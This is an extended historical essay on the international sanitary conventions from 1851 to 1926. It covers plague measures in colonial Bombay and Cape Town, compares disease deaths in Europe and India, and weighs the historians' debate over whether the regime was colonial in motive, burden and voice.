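Until 1912 the conventions imposed duties only for cholera and plague. In 1903 the delegates merely recommended that countries update their yellow fever rules to take account of mosquitoes. The conventions did not cover typhus and smallpox until 1926, and even then a government had to report them only when they became epidemic. None of the conventions covered tuberculosis, which killed far more Europeans than cholera did by 1900, or malaria, a major cause of death in many colonies. Influenza remained outside the system even after the pandemic of 1918.

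Europeans also carried diseases abroad, but no sanitary convention ever required ships to report measles. In 1875 a British warship brought measles from Sydney to Fiji, where the epidemic killed perhaps a quarter of the islanders.

The choice of diseases fits the colonial reading, since cholera and plague were the diseases Europeans most feared from the East, but there was also a practical reason for it. Quarantine could do little against tuberculosis, which was already common on both sides of nearly every border and could take years to cause symptoms. Cholera and plague arrived suddenly, and ports already had stations and rules for them. This reason explains the omission of smallpox less well, because a vaccine had existed for a century and health officers could recognise the disease by sight.

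### Permanent offices in Washington and Paris

In 1902, American republics set up the first permanent body to distribute news between the conferences, a regional office in Washington that became the Pan American Sanitary Bureau. The US surgeon general headed it, and it gathered the reports on the health of ports that the United States had wanted since 1881.

In 1903 the delegates in Paris planned a health office for a wider group of states, modelled on the international bureau of weights and measures. It would collect information from national health authorities, publish regular reports and be funded by its members. The 1907 agreement that created the OIHP followed this plan. It sorted members into six classes by how much they paid and gave members in the higher-paying classes more votes.

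Colonies could also become members. British India, Algeria and French Indochina were among those that did, each represented by officials who answered to an imperial government, so Britain and France could influence more than one vote. Colonial membership also brought reports from places that a committee of European governments alone might have missed. The other members wanted information about ships from ports such as Bombay and Saigon.

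The League of Nations established its own health organisation in 1923. The OIHP declined to be absorbed into it, so by the mid-1920s offices in Washington, Paris and Geneva were collecting some of the same information.

### The wider network of 1926

The 1926 convention connected these offices. According to the US State Department's *International Sanitary Convention* (1926), a government now had to notify the OIHP as well as foreign diplomats by telegram. The OIHP then had to pass the news immediately to embassies in Paris and to national health authorities. These telegrams had the same priority as other official messages. Governments also promised to answer the OIHP's questions about the listed diseases and to send it regular reports on plague among rats in their ports.

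Asia already had a faster channel, a bureau that the League had opened in Singapore in 1925 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity. Ports sent the bureau regular telegrams, and it broadcast summaries by radio, so a health officer could learn about an outbreak before a ship from the infected port arrived. The convention authorised the OIHP to make arrangements with the Pan American bureau and with the League's health committee, and it mentioned the committee's Singapore bureau by name. Another clause ensured that no other body could replace the OIHP. Japan reserved the right to send its notices through Singapore instead of directly to Paris.

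*Globalizing the 1926 International Sanitary Convention* (2011) describes a shift from relying on quarantine to relying on information, organised through regional networks. The convention's rules for ships reflect this shift. Port officials had to base their measures on conditions on board and the health record of the voyage, and the convention called its measures a "maximum". Every ship outside national coastal trade needed regular treatment against rats, or proof that it had hardly any, whichever continent it came from. Certificates lasted six months. Travellers recently vaccinated against cholera could avoid isolation even if they arrived on an infected ship.

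The delegates kept a long section on the pilgrimage but changed some of its terms. Ships had to provide two latrines instead of one for every hundred pilgrims, and extra space on the open deck. Wealthier pilgrims on ordinary ships lost some of their privileges, because the health measures now applied to pilgrims "irrespective of class". In the Persian Gulf, the ordinary rules replaced most of the special ones. Persia objected that there was no reason to mention the Gulf separately, and Britain replied that the objection could not change the existing arrangements there.

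The World and Japan Database's *International Sanitary Convention* (1926) says the convention took effect on 28 March 1928, while the UK Parliament's *International Sanitary Convention (1926)* (1926) gives 31 May. The treaty needed ten ratifications to take effect and then bound each later party from the day it deposited its ratification, so the later date may apply only to Britain.

### Who signed for the colonies

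In the earlier conventions, an imperial government usually represented its possessions. Britain's king signed as Emperor of India in 1903 and 1912. His delegation in 1912 included Sir Benjamin Franklin, a former head of the Indian Medical Service, but India did not sign separately. Britain could also extend a treaty to individual colonies, as it did for Natal with the 1903 convention, according to the UK Parliament's *Natal*.

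The 1926 convention explicitly allowed a government to leave out any of its colonies, protectorates or mandated territories (lands it administered under the League of Nations) when it joined, and to bring them in later. The list of parties therefore includes Barbados, Fiji and the Falkland Islands alongside sovereign states.

Some territories had their own entries but were represented by officials of the powers that controlled them. Georges Harismendy, a French foreign ministry official, signed for France, Morocco, Syria and Lebanon. France and the territories it controlled accounted for nine of the 67 entries. India now signed separately, through D. T. Chadwick, a British civil servant. Egypt protested against the presence of a delegate for Sudan, which Egypt claimed as its own territory but Britain largely ran. The Hejaz, by then an independent kingdom, sent its own representative to the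 conference, which again set rules for the pilgrimage.

Imperial governments sometimes used their position to protect a colony from disease. The Dutch reserved the right to take stricter measures in the East Indies against ships from places with plague among rats. But Britain reserved the right not to apply one of the new rules in colonies where it was impractical. The rule required governments to make the reporting of individual cases compulsory within their territory, which the 1903 convention had only urged. India accepted the rule only in large cities and during epidemics.

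China and Persia, which were not colonies, made reservations about the same duty, so a shortage of doctors and local health offices was probably a real obstacle. India's government still had to protect other countries by stopping infected passengers from boarding ships, but in much of India it did not have to make anyone report cases of cholera or plague among its own population.

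## Plague controls in colonial ports and the results of the regime

The sanitary conventions dealt mainly with ships, travellers and goods, and left governments largely free to decide how to treat their own subjects on land. When plague reached Bombay in 1896 and Cape Town in 1901, colonial officials used that freedom to break into homes and move thousands of people into camps.

### The outbreak in Bombay

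A doctor named Viegas identified Bombay's first official plague case in September 1896, although the municipal commissioner, P. C. H. Snow, later concluded that the disease had been there since August. On 30 September the provincial governor telegraphed that the plague was of a "mild type" and that Snow saw no cause for serious alarm.

On 6 October the city's officers received emergency powers under a municipal law of 1888. They could force their way into a house without notice, disinfect it, destroy bedding and clothes, take plague patients to hospital and stop the other occupants from leaving. Workers poured carbolic acid into the sewers and burned sulphur in grain warehouses. Much of this effort went into drains and dirt because doctors did not yet know that fleas spread plague.

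Residents objected most to the hospitals. On 29 October a crowd attacked the Arthur Road hospital, and Snow wrote that people of every class viewed forced removal "with the wildest hostility".

One estimate is that 100,000 people had fled Bombay by January 1897, while Gateway House's *Lessons from the Bombay Plague* (2020) reports that the city's population fell from 846,000 to 450,000 by February. People fled both the disease and the searches, and some carried plague inland by train. Forced removal, which was meant to contain the epidemic, therefore probably helped to spread it.

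### Foreign quarantines and the Act of 1897

Foreign ports reacted within weeks. Basra imposed 21 days' quarantine on arrivals from Bombay on 8 October, Constantinople imposed 10 days on 16 October, and Malta later required 20. France held ships for seven days and banned rags, old clothes, bedding and raw hides. Russia announced that it would treat the whole of India as infected. No convention yet covered plague, so governments could set whatever restrictions they liked.

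Lord Elgin, the viceroy, later gave several reasons for passing a special law against the epidemic, including the high death toll, the danger of plague spreading, and the fear that foreign powers would impose restrictions "disastrous to the commerce of the country".

The government had legal reasons too. Bombay's emergency powers did not apply elsewhere. The railway law let staff refuse to carry infectious passengers, but officials in Lahore were unsure whether they could take a patient off a train and keep him in a temporary hospital. The government also doubted that the quarantine law of 1870 covered medical inspection of people leaving by sea.

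On 28 January 1897 the government introduced a bill in the viceroy's legislative council, which passed it a week later as the Epidemic Diseases Act. The Act had only four sections. It let the government issue any temporary regulations it thought necessary against a dangerous epidemic, inspect and detain ships and travellers, and segregate people suspected of infection. Disobeying the regulations became a crime, and nobody could sue an official for acts done in good faith.

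Some of the council's Indian members had doubts but accepted the bill. R. M. Sayani said the haste left the public no time to comment, but he feared India's "excommunication" from world trade. The Maharaja of Darbhanga warned that health officers would fail if they worked against popular feeling. Ananda Charlu got the words "temporary accommodation" added to the clause on segregation, to reassure people that segregation need not mean a hospital. Bisambhar Nath wanted communities to be able to run their own camps, partly because many Muslim women lived in seclusion from unrelated men.

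### What the convention required in India

The plague conference opened in Venice later in February, and delegates signed its convention in March. By then most of the harshest measures in Bombay were in place.

| Measure in India | When it began | Did the 1897 convention require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forced entry, removal to hospital and destruction of belongings in Bombay | October 1896 | No |
| Medical inspection of railway passengers inside India | October 1896 | No |
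| Ban on all pilgrim sailings | February 1897 | No, it regulated pilgrim ships instead |
| Medical inspection of people leaving infected ports by sea | Early 1897 | Yes |
| Reports of plague cases to other governments | 1896, informally | Yes |

India rewrote its rules for arriving and departing vessels to match the convention, which thus explains the checks on ships but not the house searches. Bombay's officers received their powers two days before Basra imposed its quarantine, so they were not responding to foreign restrictions, although they may have expected some.

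No treaty required the ban on the pilgrimage, but it was not entirely voluntary, since the government's own order cited pressure from Europe. The government imposed the ban partly to protect its exports. According to the historian Sandhya Polu, delegates at Venice praised the ban and the medical inspections, and India avoided an embargo on its goods.

The pilgrims also faced opposition within India. When the government proposed sending them through Madras, the city's chamber of commerce, its harbour board and an Indian political association protested. They feared infection from Bombay, as people in Marseille did.

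### Resistance and retreat

British officials enforced the rules most harshly in Poona, a city inland from Bombay. From March 1897, soldiers under Walter Rand, the head of the city's plague committee, searched houses there. Residents complained that the soldiers entered women's rooms, damaged shrines and took healthy people to the camps. On 22 June, as the British celebrated Queen Victoria's Diamond Jubilee, two brothers named Chapekar ambushed and killed Rand and an army lieutenant who was travelling behind him.

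Indian newspapers had warned of trouble, and several objected less to plague control itself than to the people who carried it out. *Mumbai Vaibhav* feared that junior officers would abuse the power to demolish houses. The editor of *Paisa Akhbar* in Lahore received letters about inspectors who took bribes. *Subodh Sindhu* claimed that people would rather die of plague than live under the rules.

The government first responded with force, jailing the nationalist editor Bal Gangadhar Tilak for sedition. But in March 1898 a riot broke out in Bombay when officials tried to examine a sick girl, and over the following years the authorities relied less on compulsion. They used fewer soldiers, let religious and caste communities run their own hospitals and encouraged inoculation. None of this broke the convention, which is further evidence that the searches had been a domestic choice.

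As ScienceNordic reports, the gentler policy avoided the worst confrontations but did not stop the plague. More than a million people in India died of it in 1907, long after the government had eased the searches. Neither approach could have achieved much while infected rats lived in people's houses and travelled with grain.

### Cape Town in 1901

The Cape Colony also used plague measures to separate people by race. According to the South African Jewish Board of Deputies' *The Bubonic Plague and the Jews in Cape Town, 1901*, a steamer from Argentina brought the first cases in March 1900. Officials quarantined the crew and hushed up the cases. In November the disease appeared among Africans in King William's Town, which encouraged a belief that Africans were especially susceptible.

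South African History Online's *Ndabeni* dates the Cape Town outbreak to 7 February 1901. Ten days later, according to the Lyttelton Times' *Bubonic Plague* (1901), a thousand African dockworkers were on strike because they feared the plague, and a steamer bound for Australia had refused to take passengers or mail from the port.

Officials then moved between 6,000 and 7,000 Africans out of the city to Uitvlugt, a camp about eight kilometres away, and housed them in prefabricated buildings bought from the army. A photograph held by South African History Online shows Africans protesting against the removal.

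The colony's medical officer, Gregory, later published figures for plague cases across the Cape:

| Group, as officials classified it | Cases | Share who died |
|---|---|---|
| Europeans | 214 | 34.1% |
| "Aboriginal Natives" | 192 | 42.7% |
| "Coloured persons", chiefly people of mixed descent and Malays | 436 | 56.7% |

Africans accounted for fewer than a quarter of the cases, slightly fewer than Europeans did. These totals do not show each group's risk per person, since the groups differed in size, and the removal itself may have changed who fell ill. But they fit the conclusion, drawn by Epprecht (2010) from earlier research, that Africans were neither the main source of the plague nor its main victims. The medical evidence does not readily explain why officials removed Africans as a group but let other communities with more cases stay in the city.

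The legal authority for the removals came from domestic law. Swanson (1977), in *The Sanitation Syndrome*, traces it to the emergency powers in the colony's public health laws, which let a minister issue any regulations he thought an outbreak required. Officials had been considering separate housing for Africans since the 1890s, but some white employers preferred to keep their workers close by, and plague helped to overcome their opposition.

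Later events also suggest that infection was not the only motive. In 1902 the colony passed a law to make such settlements permanent. Once the alarm had faded, employers again resisted losing their workers, and by August 1904 police had orders to leave employed and "respectable" Africans alone, even though the camp, now called Ndabeni, had 4,000 empty places. Having a job should have made no difference if officials still regarded Africans in the city as a danger to health.

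Historians disagree about how much health fears contributed to segregation. *Public health and society in Cape Town, 1880-1910* (Van Heyningen, 1989) treats them as a powerful cause because Victorian society sincerely held them. Swanson came to put more emphasis on labour, arguing that the policy gave white employers access to black workers without "the heavy cost of urbanization" (quoted in Kinkead-Weekes, 1985, *Africans in Cape Town*). These explanations are compatible, since officials could fear infection and also want cheap, controlled labour.

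Plague had similar consequences in Johannesburg. On 8 April 1904 the authorities burned down a district where Indians and Africans lived and moved more than 3,000 people to a camp twelve miles from the centre. *Pneumonic Plague in Johannesburg, South Africa, 1904* describes this as the first step towards the township of Soweto.

### White's archival evidence

In *Global Risks, Divergent Pandemics* (2017), the sociologist Alexandre White looks for a link between the removals and the international rules by comparing plague with smallpox, which was also spreading in Cape Town in 1901. Smallpox was contagious and deadly too, but officials did not respond to it with mass removals. White attributes the difference to European governments, which feared plague and made demands on any place that had it, but made no such demands over smallpox. Local officials who already wanted racial control could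 then present it as a response to an international danger. The colonial files he used include despatches from London about the outbreak and about Dutch precautions against plague.

The comparison is useful because it holds the city and its government constant, but the two diseases also differed in other ways. Smallpox was familiar at the Cape and doctors had a vaccine for it, while plague was new there and they disagreed about how it spread. Foreign pressure may also have been weaker than White implies. *Bubonic Plague at the Cape* (1901), an editorial in a British medical weekly, said that the outbreak was causing scarcely more concern than twenty cases of mumps or measles. But it described the concern of British readers, not of the port officials who decided whether to admit ships from Cape Town.

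White (2020), in *Historical linkages*, connects disease control in Ceylon more directly to trade. White quotes a letter from the British governor, Joseph West Ridgeway, who feared that Indian labourers landing without health checks would "scatter the seeds of disease" across the island. An outbreak could have led Europe to shut out Ceylon's tea. White reports that officials were prepared to give up all trade with India to avoid this.

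The letter shows that a colonial government restricted people's movement with its European customers in mind. White argues in *Epidemic Orientalism* that colonies did this more generally. The letter does not show that the sanitary conventions required the restrictions. The conventions limited the measures one state could take against another's ships, but not what a colonial government could do to Indian labourers or African dockworkers.

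### Deaths in Europe and India

Europe outside Russia had about as many people as India in 1900, so even rough totals of cholera and plague deaths in the two regions can be compared.

| Disease and period | Europe outside Russia | India |
|---|---|---|
| Cholera, 1890s | Tens of thousands | Roughly four million |
| Plague, 1899–1947 in Europe and 1896–1930 in India | 457 reported | About 12 million |

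On average, India lost as many people to plague every twelve hours as Europe reported in half a century.

The Indian figures are uncertain because village watchmen reported many of the deaths, usually without a doctor's diagnosis, and may have confused cholera with other diarrhoeal diseases. The cholera totals in the table are therefore only a rough guide to the scale of deaths. Including Russia, which lost about 300,000 people to cholera in 1892 alone, would raise the European total considerably.

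The European plague figure comes from *The Third Plague Pandemic in Europe*, which compiled 1,692 cases from American public health bulletins. It misses some outbreaks, including one that Italy hid at Taranto in 1945, in which 15 people died. Some of the recorded cases may not have been plague, because laboratories had confirmed only a minority. But even if the true number of deaths were ten times higher, the toll would still be far below India's.

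The conventions should not be credited with this difference, since they did not keep plague out of Europe. Marseille had outbreaks in 13 separate years, Lisbon in ten and Liverpool in nine, but the outbreaks stayed small. *The Third Plague Pandemic in Europe* attributes the disappearance of plague to better hygiene and the absence of wild rodents that could sustain it. Black rats, which nested in the walls and roofs of houses in India, were rare in Europe outside port warehouses, and Europe's common brown rats lived mainly in sewers and cellars. In a three-year survey in Suffolk, investigators found only 60 infected rats among more than 266,000.

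Port controls may also have helped. Health officers looked for sick passengers and dead rats on arriving ships, and isolated patients and their contacts. But cities were clearing slums and improving drains in the same decades, so the national totals do not show the effect of each separately.

### Hamburg in 1892

Cholera is a better test, because western European countries stopped having large epidemics at different times. Britain's last was in 1866, a quarter of a century before any convention took general effect. Cholera killed about 120,000 people in Spain in 1885. The last large epidemic in a western European city struck Hamburg in August 1892 and killed about 8,600 people in a few weeks.

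The three main explanations for why such epidemics ended are clean water and sewers, inspection at European ports, and the checks in Egypt and the Red Sea. Hamburg provides some evidence on each.

Hamburg piped unfiltered water from the river Elbe to households. The neighbouring Prussian city of Altona took its water from the same river, below Hamburg's sewage outlets, but filtered it through beds of sand. About 13 in every 1,000 people died of cholera in Hamburg, compared with about two in Altona, and some of Altona's victims had probably caught the disease in Hamburg. Koch, whom the German government sent to investigate, found the same contrast along the boundary between the cities. One group of buildings on the Hamburg side that received Altona's water escaped cholera almost entirely.

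The two cities shared a climate, a port and much of their daily traffic, so filtration is by far the best explanation for the difference. Hamburg opened its own filtration plant in 1893 and never had another epidemic on that scale.

Events that autumn also give some support to port inspection. Ships brought cholera cases from Hamburg to Britain, where health officers isolated the patients and traced the other passengers, and the disease did not spread. But British towns also had much safer water than Hamburg. Inspection probably reduced the number of infected people who reached those towns, and clean water made it less likely that anyone the inspectors missed would start an epidemic.

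The checks in the Near East could not have protected Hamburg, because the epidemic had reached Europe overland through Russia. They may have worked better on the route through Egypt, by which cholera had reached southern Europe in 1865. Tens of thousands of people died on the pilgrimage in 1893, but cholera did not reach southern Europe through Egypt that year. In 1902 the disease entered Egypt and killed more than 30,000 people, yet western Europe again avoided a large epidemic. Europe's own water supplies and port inspections therefore probably mattered more than the checks in the Near East.

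The Hamburg epidemic also showed a weakness in relying on governments to report disease. The historian Richard Evans has shown that the city's leaders, many of them merchants, delayed announcing the epidemic for fear of damaging trade, and ships continued to leave with clean bills of health. The notification rules of 1893 were partly meant to prevent this, but Italy still concealed a cholera epidemic in Naples in 1911, despite having accepted a duty to report its first cases immediately.

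### Koch's and Fidler's judgements

In 1894 Koch called the cholera treaties superfluous. According to Fidler, Koch thought every country should "seize cholera by the throat and stamp it out". Hamburg's experience supports his view, since a sand filter would have saved more lives there than any treaty then in force.

But Koch's policy depended on each country's ability to carry it out. Germany had laboratories, trained health officers and money for waterworks. In India, the colonial government spent little on clean water outside the larger towns and army stations, and the conventions did not require it to spend more. Koch's objection also does not address the treaties' other purpose of limiting restrictions on trade.

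Fidler judges that in the first half of the twentieth century, domestic sanitary and public health reforms did more than treaties to reduce illness and death from infectious disease in many Western countries. That seems right, but the comparison favours domestic reform because it includes infections such as typhoid, which clean water reduced and the sanitary treaties did not address. The narrower evidence on cholera leads to the same conclusion.

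### Did the treaties reduce trade losses?

The conventions were more likely to reduce the cost of quarantine than to reduce disease, because governments controlled quarantine directly. In 1834, French ports required ships from Constantinople to spend 60 days in quarantine, far longer than the five- and ten-day limits of 1903.

The treaties caused only part of this change. Britain had relaxed quarantine without a treaty, and better-equipped steamships made long waits harder to justify. The legal limits also do not show how long ships waited, because ports could ignore a maximum or require a shorter wait.

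India's trade figures give some idea of the stakes. Private seaborne trade fell 9%, from 1,836 million rupees in the financial year 1895–96 to 1,668 million in 1897–98, according to the official statistical abstract for British India. Trade with Europe accounted for about four-fifths of the drop. The total recovered to 1,811 million rupees the following year, by which time the plague convention had restricted what other governments could ban.

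The timing is consistent with the convention having helped trade recover. But India also suffered a severe famine in 1896 and 1897, which left less grain to export, and the flight of residents from Bombay disrupted the city's mills and docks. The trade totals do not show how much of the fall came from foreign quarantine or how much of the recovery came from the convention.

To measure the treaties' effect, historians would need records of how long ships waited before and after each convention, at ports that applied the rules and at ports that did not. They would also need to know what cargo spoiled and which voyages merchants cancelled. A fair calculation would include the cost of the checks themselves, from Egypt's payments to the Alexandria council to the savings Central Asian pilgrims lost when the sailings from Bombay stopped.

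## How historians dispute the colonial reading

Writers who call the sanitary conferences colonial do not all make the same accusation. The colonial reading combines four claims, and evidence for one may do little for the others:

1. Governments made the rules in order to protect Europe.
2. The checks, costs and delays fell mainly on other peoples.
3. Those peoples had no real say in the rules.
4. The pattern continued after the colonies became independent.

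Howard-Jones, who later wrote the WHO's history of the conferences, made the claim about motive as early as 1950. He argued that international health work began because governments wanted to protect favoured nations, most of them European, from infection by less favoured ones in the East, and not from "a wish for the general betterment of the health of the world". Aginam, who quotes this passage, also reports Fidler's finding that fear of "Asiatic cholera" dominated six conferences between 1866 and 1894, each of which followed a new scare in Europe. Fidler's count of the 1903 articles supports the claim about burdens, since 71% of them concern places or events outside Europe.

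Aginam accepts that trade and inconsistent quarantines helped bring governments together. But he thinks other scholars have played down the wish to keep out foreign disease. He traces that wish to a distinction between "civilised" and "barbarian" peoples that Europeans had drawn since Columbus's voyages, and he believes it still shapes health diplomacy.

Huber argues that the conferences had an openly European agenda, that the Ottoman Empire and Egypt were expected to pay for much of the barrier against disease, and that European delegates hardly treated their Ottoman, Egyptian and Persian colleagues as equals. She draws parallels with the Covid-19 pandemic but does not trace any particular rule from the conferences to the present. White, however, argues that international disease control has aimed to protect the West from everyone else since the nineteenth century.

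### Epidemic Orientalism

White calls the outlook behind this "epidemic Orientalism", adapting a term from the Palestinian-American literary scholar Edward Said, whose book *Orientalism* (1978) examined how Westerners wrote about the East. Said used the term for both a style of thought that divides the world into "the Orient" and "the Occident" and the institutions that described, taught about and ruled the Orient. In his account, knowledge and power supported each other, since an official who "knew" that Eastern peoples could not govern themselves had a reason to govern them.

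In *Review of Epidemic Orientalism*, Fuentes describes White's concept of epidemic Orientalism as a dominant way of framing infectious disease that separates "the West from the rest". People who think this way expect epidemics to begin elsewhere and then threaten the West, so they equate disease control with keeping infection out. White argues that this outlook motivated the first international rules and survived later changes in medicine and politics. He opens his book with Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), in which a plague crosses the world before it reaches Britain.

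White thinks the outlook has also harmed Westerners by encouraging them to believe that epidemics could no longer overwhelm rich countries. In March 2020 Donald Trump described body bags in the hallways of a hospital in Queens, New York, where he grew up. He said he had seen such things before only on television, "in faraway lands".

Epidemic Orientalism may help explain why the conventions covered plague decades before smallpox. But the idea is hard to test, because prejudice and self-interest would usually have led to the same policy. For example, when the Ottomans asked in 1885 for checks on ships from infected European ports, delegates had both motives for ignoring the request.

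Western governments also applied harsh measures to Europeans. After cholera struck Hamburg in 1892, the US president ordered twenty days' quarantine for ships bringing immigrants, most of whom came from Europe. New Yorkers were especially suspicious of Jews from the Russian Empire. White could correctly reply that racial and class prejudice also operated within the West. But if epidemic Orientalism covers suspicion of any poor or foreign group, it does less to explain why the conferences concentrated on Egypt and the Red Sea.

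### Trade, peace and the wish to protect Europe

In *Disease, Diplomacy and International Commerce*, Mark Harrison finds different motives in the decades before 1851. He concludes that commercial pressure was the main cause of quarantine reform but does not by itself explain why most European governments came to want cooperation. He especially emphasizes diplomacy. After the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815, peace among the European powers made a more liberal and systematic arrangement seem possible.

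The early history of the conferences fits his argument well. Relations between European governments affected the timetable at least as much as cholera did. The French plan of 1838 lapsed when France and Britain fell out over Egypt, and war in Italy ruined the agreement of 1859. Aginam himself quotes the scholar Javed Siddiqi, who thought that Britain and France feared economic collapse more than imported disease. The delegates of 1851 also meant their rules to apply at home, as part of a common policy "in Europe and in the Orient", as Rangel de Almeida puts it. Several European governments rejected the result because of what it would have required in their own ports.

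Trade explains the later conferences less completely. It gave European governments a reason to lower barriers at home, but the French proposals of 1866 showed that they still wanted a barrier somewhere. In at least one case, fear of disease seems to have mattered more than commerce. According to Aginam, Austria-Hungary proposed the plague conference of 1897 because it feared that its Muslim subjects would catch plague from Indian pilgrims at Mecca and bring it home.

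The Europeans' quarrels are also evidence against a common European plan. Huber describes the conferences as arenas where France, Germany and Britain displayed their strength, sometimes to push through an agenda and sometimes to block one. The governments took forty-one years to agree on a treaty, which would be unlikely if they had been united by a wish to wall off the East.

But European governments could share an aim and still fight over who would control the barrier and whose ships it would delay. Their rivalry delayed the regime but did not make it fairer to Egypt. In 1892, Britain and its rivals settled part of the dispute by taking seats on the Alexandria council away from Egypt.

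The claim about motive is therefore largely right for the conferences from 1866 to 1903, if it includes protecting Europe's trade as well as its health. In 1851 trade probably mattered more. The Washington conference of 1881 does not fit the claim at all, since the United States called it to protect itself from yellow fever.

Most governments try to keep epidemics away from their own people, as the Ottomans did on their Persian frontier, so the same motive in European governments is less damning than it first appears. Le Moli (2023), in *The containment bias of the WHO International Health Regulations*, calls the European approach reasonable given what doctors knew at the time. The more serious charge is that European governments protected themselves at other people's expense.

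### The routes of cholera and the distribution of burdens

Geography could explain some of those burdens. World trade passed through what Howland (2016), in *The Limits of Transnational Governance*, calls "the cholera zone of the Indian Ocean and Mediterranean Sea". Health officers with no imperial ambitions would still have wanted a checkpoint at Suez, because traffic between the two converged there.

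But cholera also reached Europe overland through Russia. If the need for foreign supervision had depended on the disease's routes, British, French and German delegates might also have sat on a health council at Astrakhan, the Russian port where the Volga meets the Caspian Sea. The conferences never created one there; Russia was a great power and ran its own quarantine. India, which most delegates considered the source of the disease, had no such council either, because Britain would not have accepted it.

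The states with foreign-influenced councils were those where Europeans already held legal privileges and could pressure local rulers. Cholera's routes help explain why these places interested the delegates, and the difference in power explains why foreigners could supervise quarantine there but not in Russia.

Geography explains even less about how officials ran the checkpoints. Even with the stations where they were, officials could have examined all travellers at Suez by the same standard, instead of holding pilgrims for weeks and letting liners through. European governments could also have paid for the service according to how much shipping they sent through the canal.

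Defenders of the regime can fairly point out that the people who bore these burdens also received some of the benefits. In 1865, cholera from Mecca reached Alexandria before Marseille, so Egyptians had their own reasons to want returning pilgrims checked. Foreign shipowners also paid fees. A full account would weigh the protection Egypt received against the money it spent, but historians do not have the figures.

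The treaties are also not responsible for everything that colonial officials did in the name of disease control. No convention required the house searches in Bombay or the mass removals in Cape Town. Most Indians and Africans never boarded a ship, and the conventions affected them mainly through trade, which the limits on quarantine probably helped.

The claim about burdens is strongest for the Mecca pilgrims, who waited longer than other travellers, a delay that medicine only partly justified. It is also strong for Egypt, which had to pay for a service it did not control, but it is too broad for colonised peoples as a whole. Their better complaint is that the conventions required colonial governments to do so little about cholera and plague where most of the victims lived.

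### Who had a say in the rules

Huber describes the Ottoman Empire as "not merely a victim" but a critical driver in carrying out international measures, which it also used to defend its territory against cholera from India. The Ottoman government's record on the Constantinople council supports her view.

Latin American governments negotiated sanitary treaties of their own. Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay signed one in Rio de Janeiro in 1887, five years before the Venice agreement. Their interests were much like those of the Europeans. Quarantine against yellow fever had delayed ships from Brazil, and Brazil had closed its ports to dried beef from its neighbours when they had cholera. In 1924 the American republics agreed on a wider sanitary code at Havana.

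China used disease control to defend its sovereignty. Pneumonic plague killed about 60,000 people in Manchuria in the winter of 1910–11. Russia and Japan both controlled railways there, and Chinese officials feared that either might use the epidemic as an excuse to extend its power. The government put Wu Lien-teh, a Chinese doctor from Penang, in charge of the response, invited foreign experts to a conference at Mukden in April 1911, and then set up its own plague service in the region.

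States without overseas empires wanted sanitary agreements too, so such treaties are not inherently colonial. But these cases do not show that the people under the heaviest controls had influence over them. Brazil could bargain with Argentina as an equal, but Egypt under British occupation could not bargain with Britain that way. Even the Ottomans had more power in carrying out the rules than in writing them. In 1903 the other governments redesigned the Constantinople council in a treaty that the Ottoman Empire had not signed.

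Anne Sealey argues in *Globalizing the 1926 International Sanitary Convention* that the balance had changed by the thirteenth conference. Akihito Suzuki's *Globalization of Sanitary Convention in the early 20c* (2015), a set of notes on Sealey's article, records that Japan and the United States pushed for a text less centred on Europe, partly because they wanted recognition of their growing importance.

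Asian governments had already been discussing rules for their region. A League of Nations official surveyed ports in the Far East and proposed a separate sanitary convention for the region. Japan, China, Australia and British India sent comments on the draft in 1924 and 1925. By then Europeans were no longer the only ones proposing rules or responding to proposals.

Sealey acknowledges limits to the change, finding that political spheres of influence shaped the 1926 convention's regional health networks but did not entirely determine them. In the UK Parliament's list of parties to the convention, the first 37 names in alphabetical order, from Abyssinia to Finland, include 13 self-governing states outside Europe, such as Afghanistan, Chile and China, and 16 colonies or other territories under foreign rule, such as Basutoland and the Belgian Congo. The convention covered much more of the world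 than its predecessors did, but in many of the new places an imperial government had decided to join.

In *A Quest to be Global*, Tomoko Akami questions the assumption that health rules always spread outward from Europe. She studies the Far Eastern Association of Tropical Medicine, which doctors founded in American-ruled Manila in 1910. Health officials from different colonies used its congresses to compare methods and tried to organise disease control across the region. When the League's health organisation expanded into Asia in the early 1920s, it took over their scheme instead of inventing one in Geneva.

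New Mandala's *The Singapore Bureau* calls the League of Nations' Singapore office the first international system for reporting epidemics. That claim overlooks the older offices in Washington and Paris, but officials in Asia had helped create the demand for Singapore's faster service.

Akami's evidence revises the account of who wrote the rules but does little to weaken the claim that colonised people had no say. The colonial officials in the association worked for American, British, Dutch and French administrations. They knew more about Asian ports than diplomats in Paris did, and some disagreed with their governments at home, but the people they governed had not chosen them. Japanese and Chinese doctors also took part, but they came from independent countries.

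The claim that non-European peoples had no voice at the conferences is right for the pilgrims and for most people living under colonial rule, whom nobody consulted, and mostly right for Egypt after 1882. It is overstated for the Ottomans, who had a real but unequal part in the bargaining throughout, and wrong for Japan and the independent states of Latin America by the 1920s.

### When a colonial origin would matter today

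Even if critics were right about everything that happened before 1938, that would not show that the present rules are unjust. Inferring injustice from their history alone would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging something by its origin instead of by what it is or does now. European governments may have adopted the duty to report outbreaks out of fear of Asia, but a poor country that reports one today may get help sooner because of that duty. The same mistake can also make a rule look better than it is, since delegates with generous intentions can write one that does great harm.

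Origins are still relevant to some arguments. If a government defends a rule by saying that every state freely agreed to it, critics can reasonably ask who was present and who was under occupation. History can also suggest where to look for present problems, but it does not prove that they exist.

To show that the colonial pattern survived, historians could first look for a duty that continued unbroken through successive treaties. They would also need to show that it still affected similar countries in a similar way. Matching wording would not be enough, because governments sometimes abandon a rule and later adopt a similar one for new reasons.

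An institution could also preserve the pattern while the rules changed. Evidence of this might be a voting system that kept the same states in charge, or officials who continued to treat some countries mainly as sources of danger. For instance, the OIHP gave more votes to members that paid more, so a historian would want to know whether its successor kept that arrangement.

The distribution of burdens might persist even without the old rules or offices. To establish this, researchers would have to compare who paid, who faced restrictions and who received protection in each period, and consider other causes. Aginam cites WHO figures for 1993, when life expectancy was 43 years in one of the least developed countries and 78 in one of the most industrialised. The difference is appalling, but poverty, war and weak health services could produce it even under fair treaties. It supports his argument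 only if some rule or institution descended from the conferences helps to maintain it.

Le Moli makes a more promising kind of argument. She uses the legal scholar Martti Koskenniemi's idea of "structural bias", a tendency of institutions to favour certain outcomes because of deeply embedded preferences. The sanitary conferences focused on containment, trying to stop diseases from spreading between countries. She argues that their successors showed this bias by keeping that focus instead of trying to stop new pathogens from passing from animals to people.

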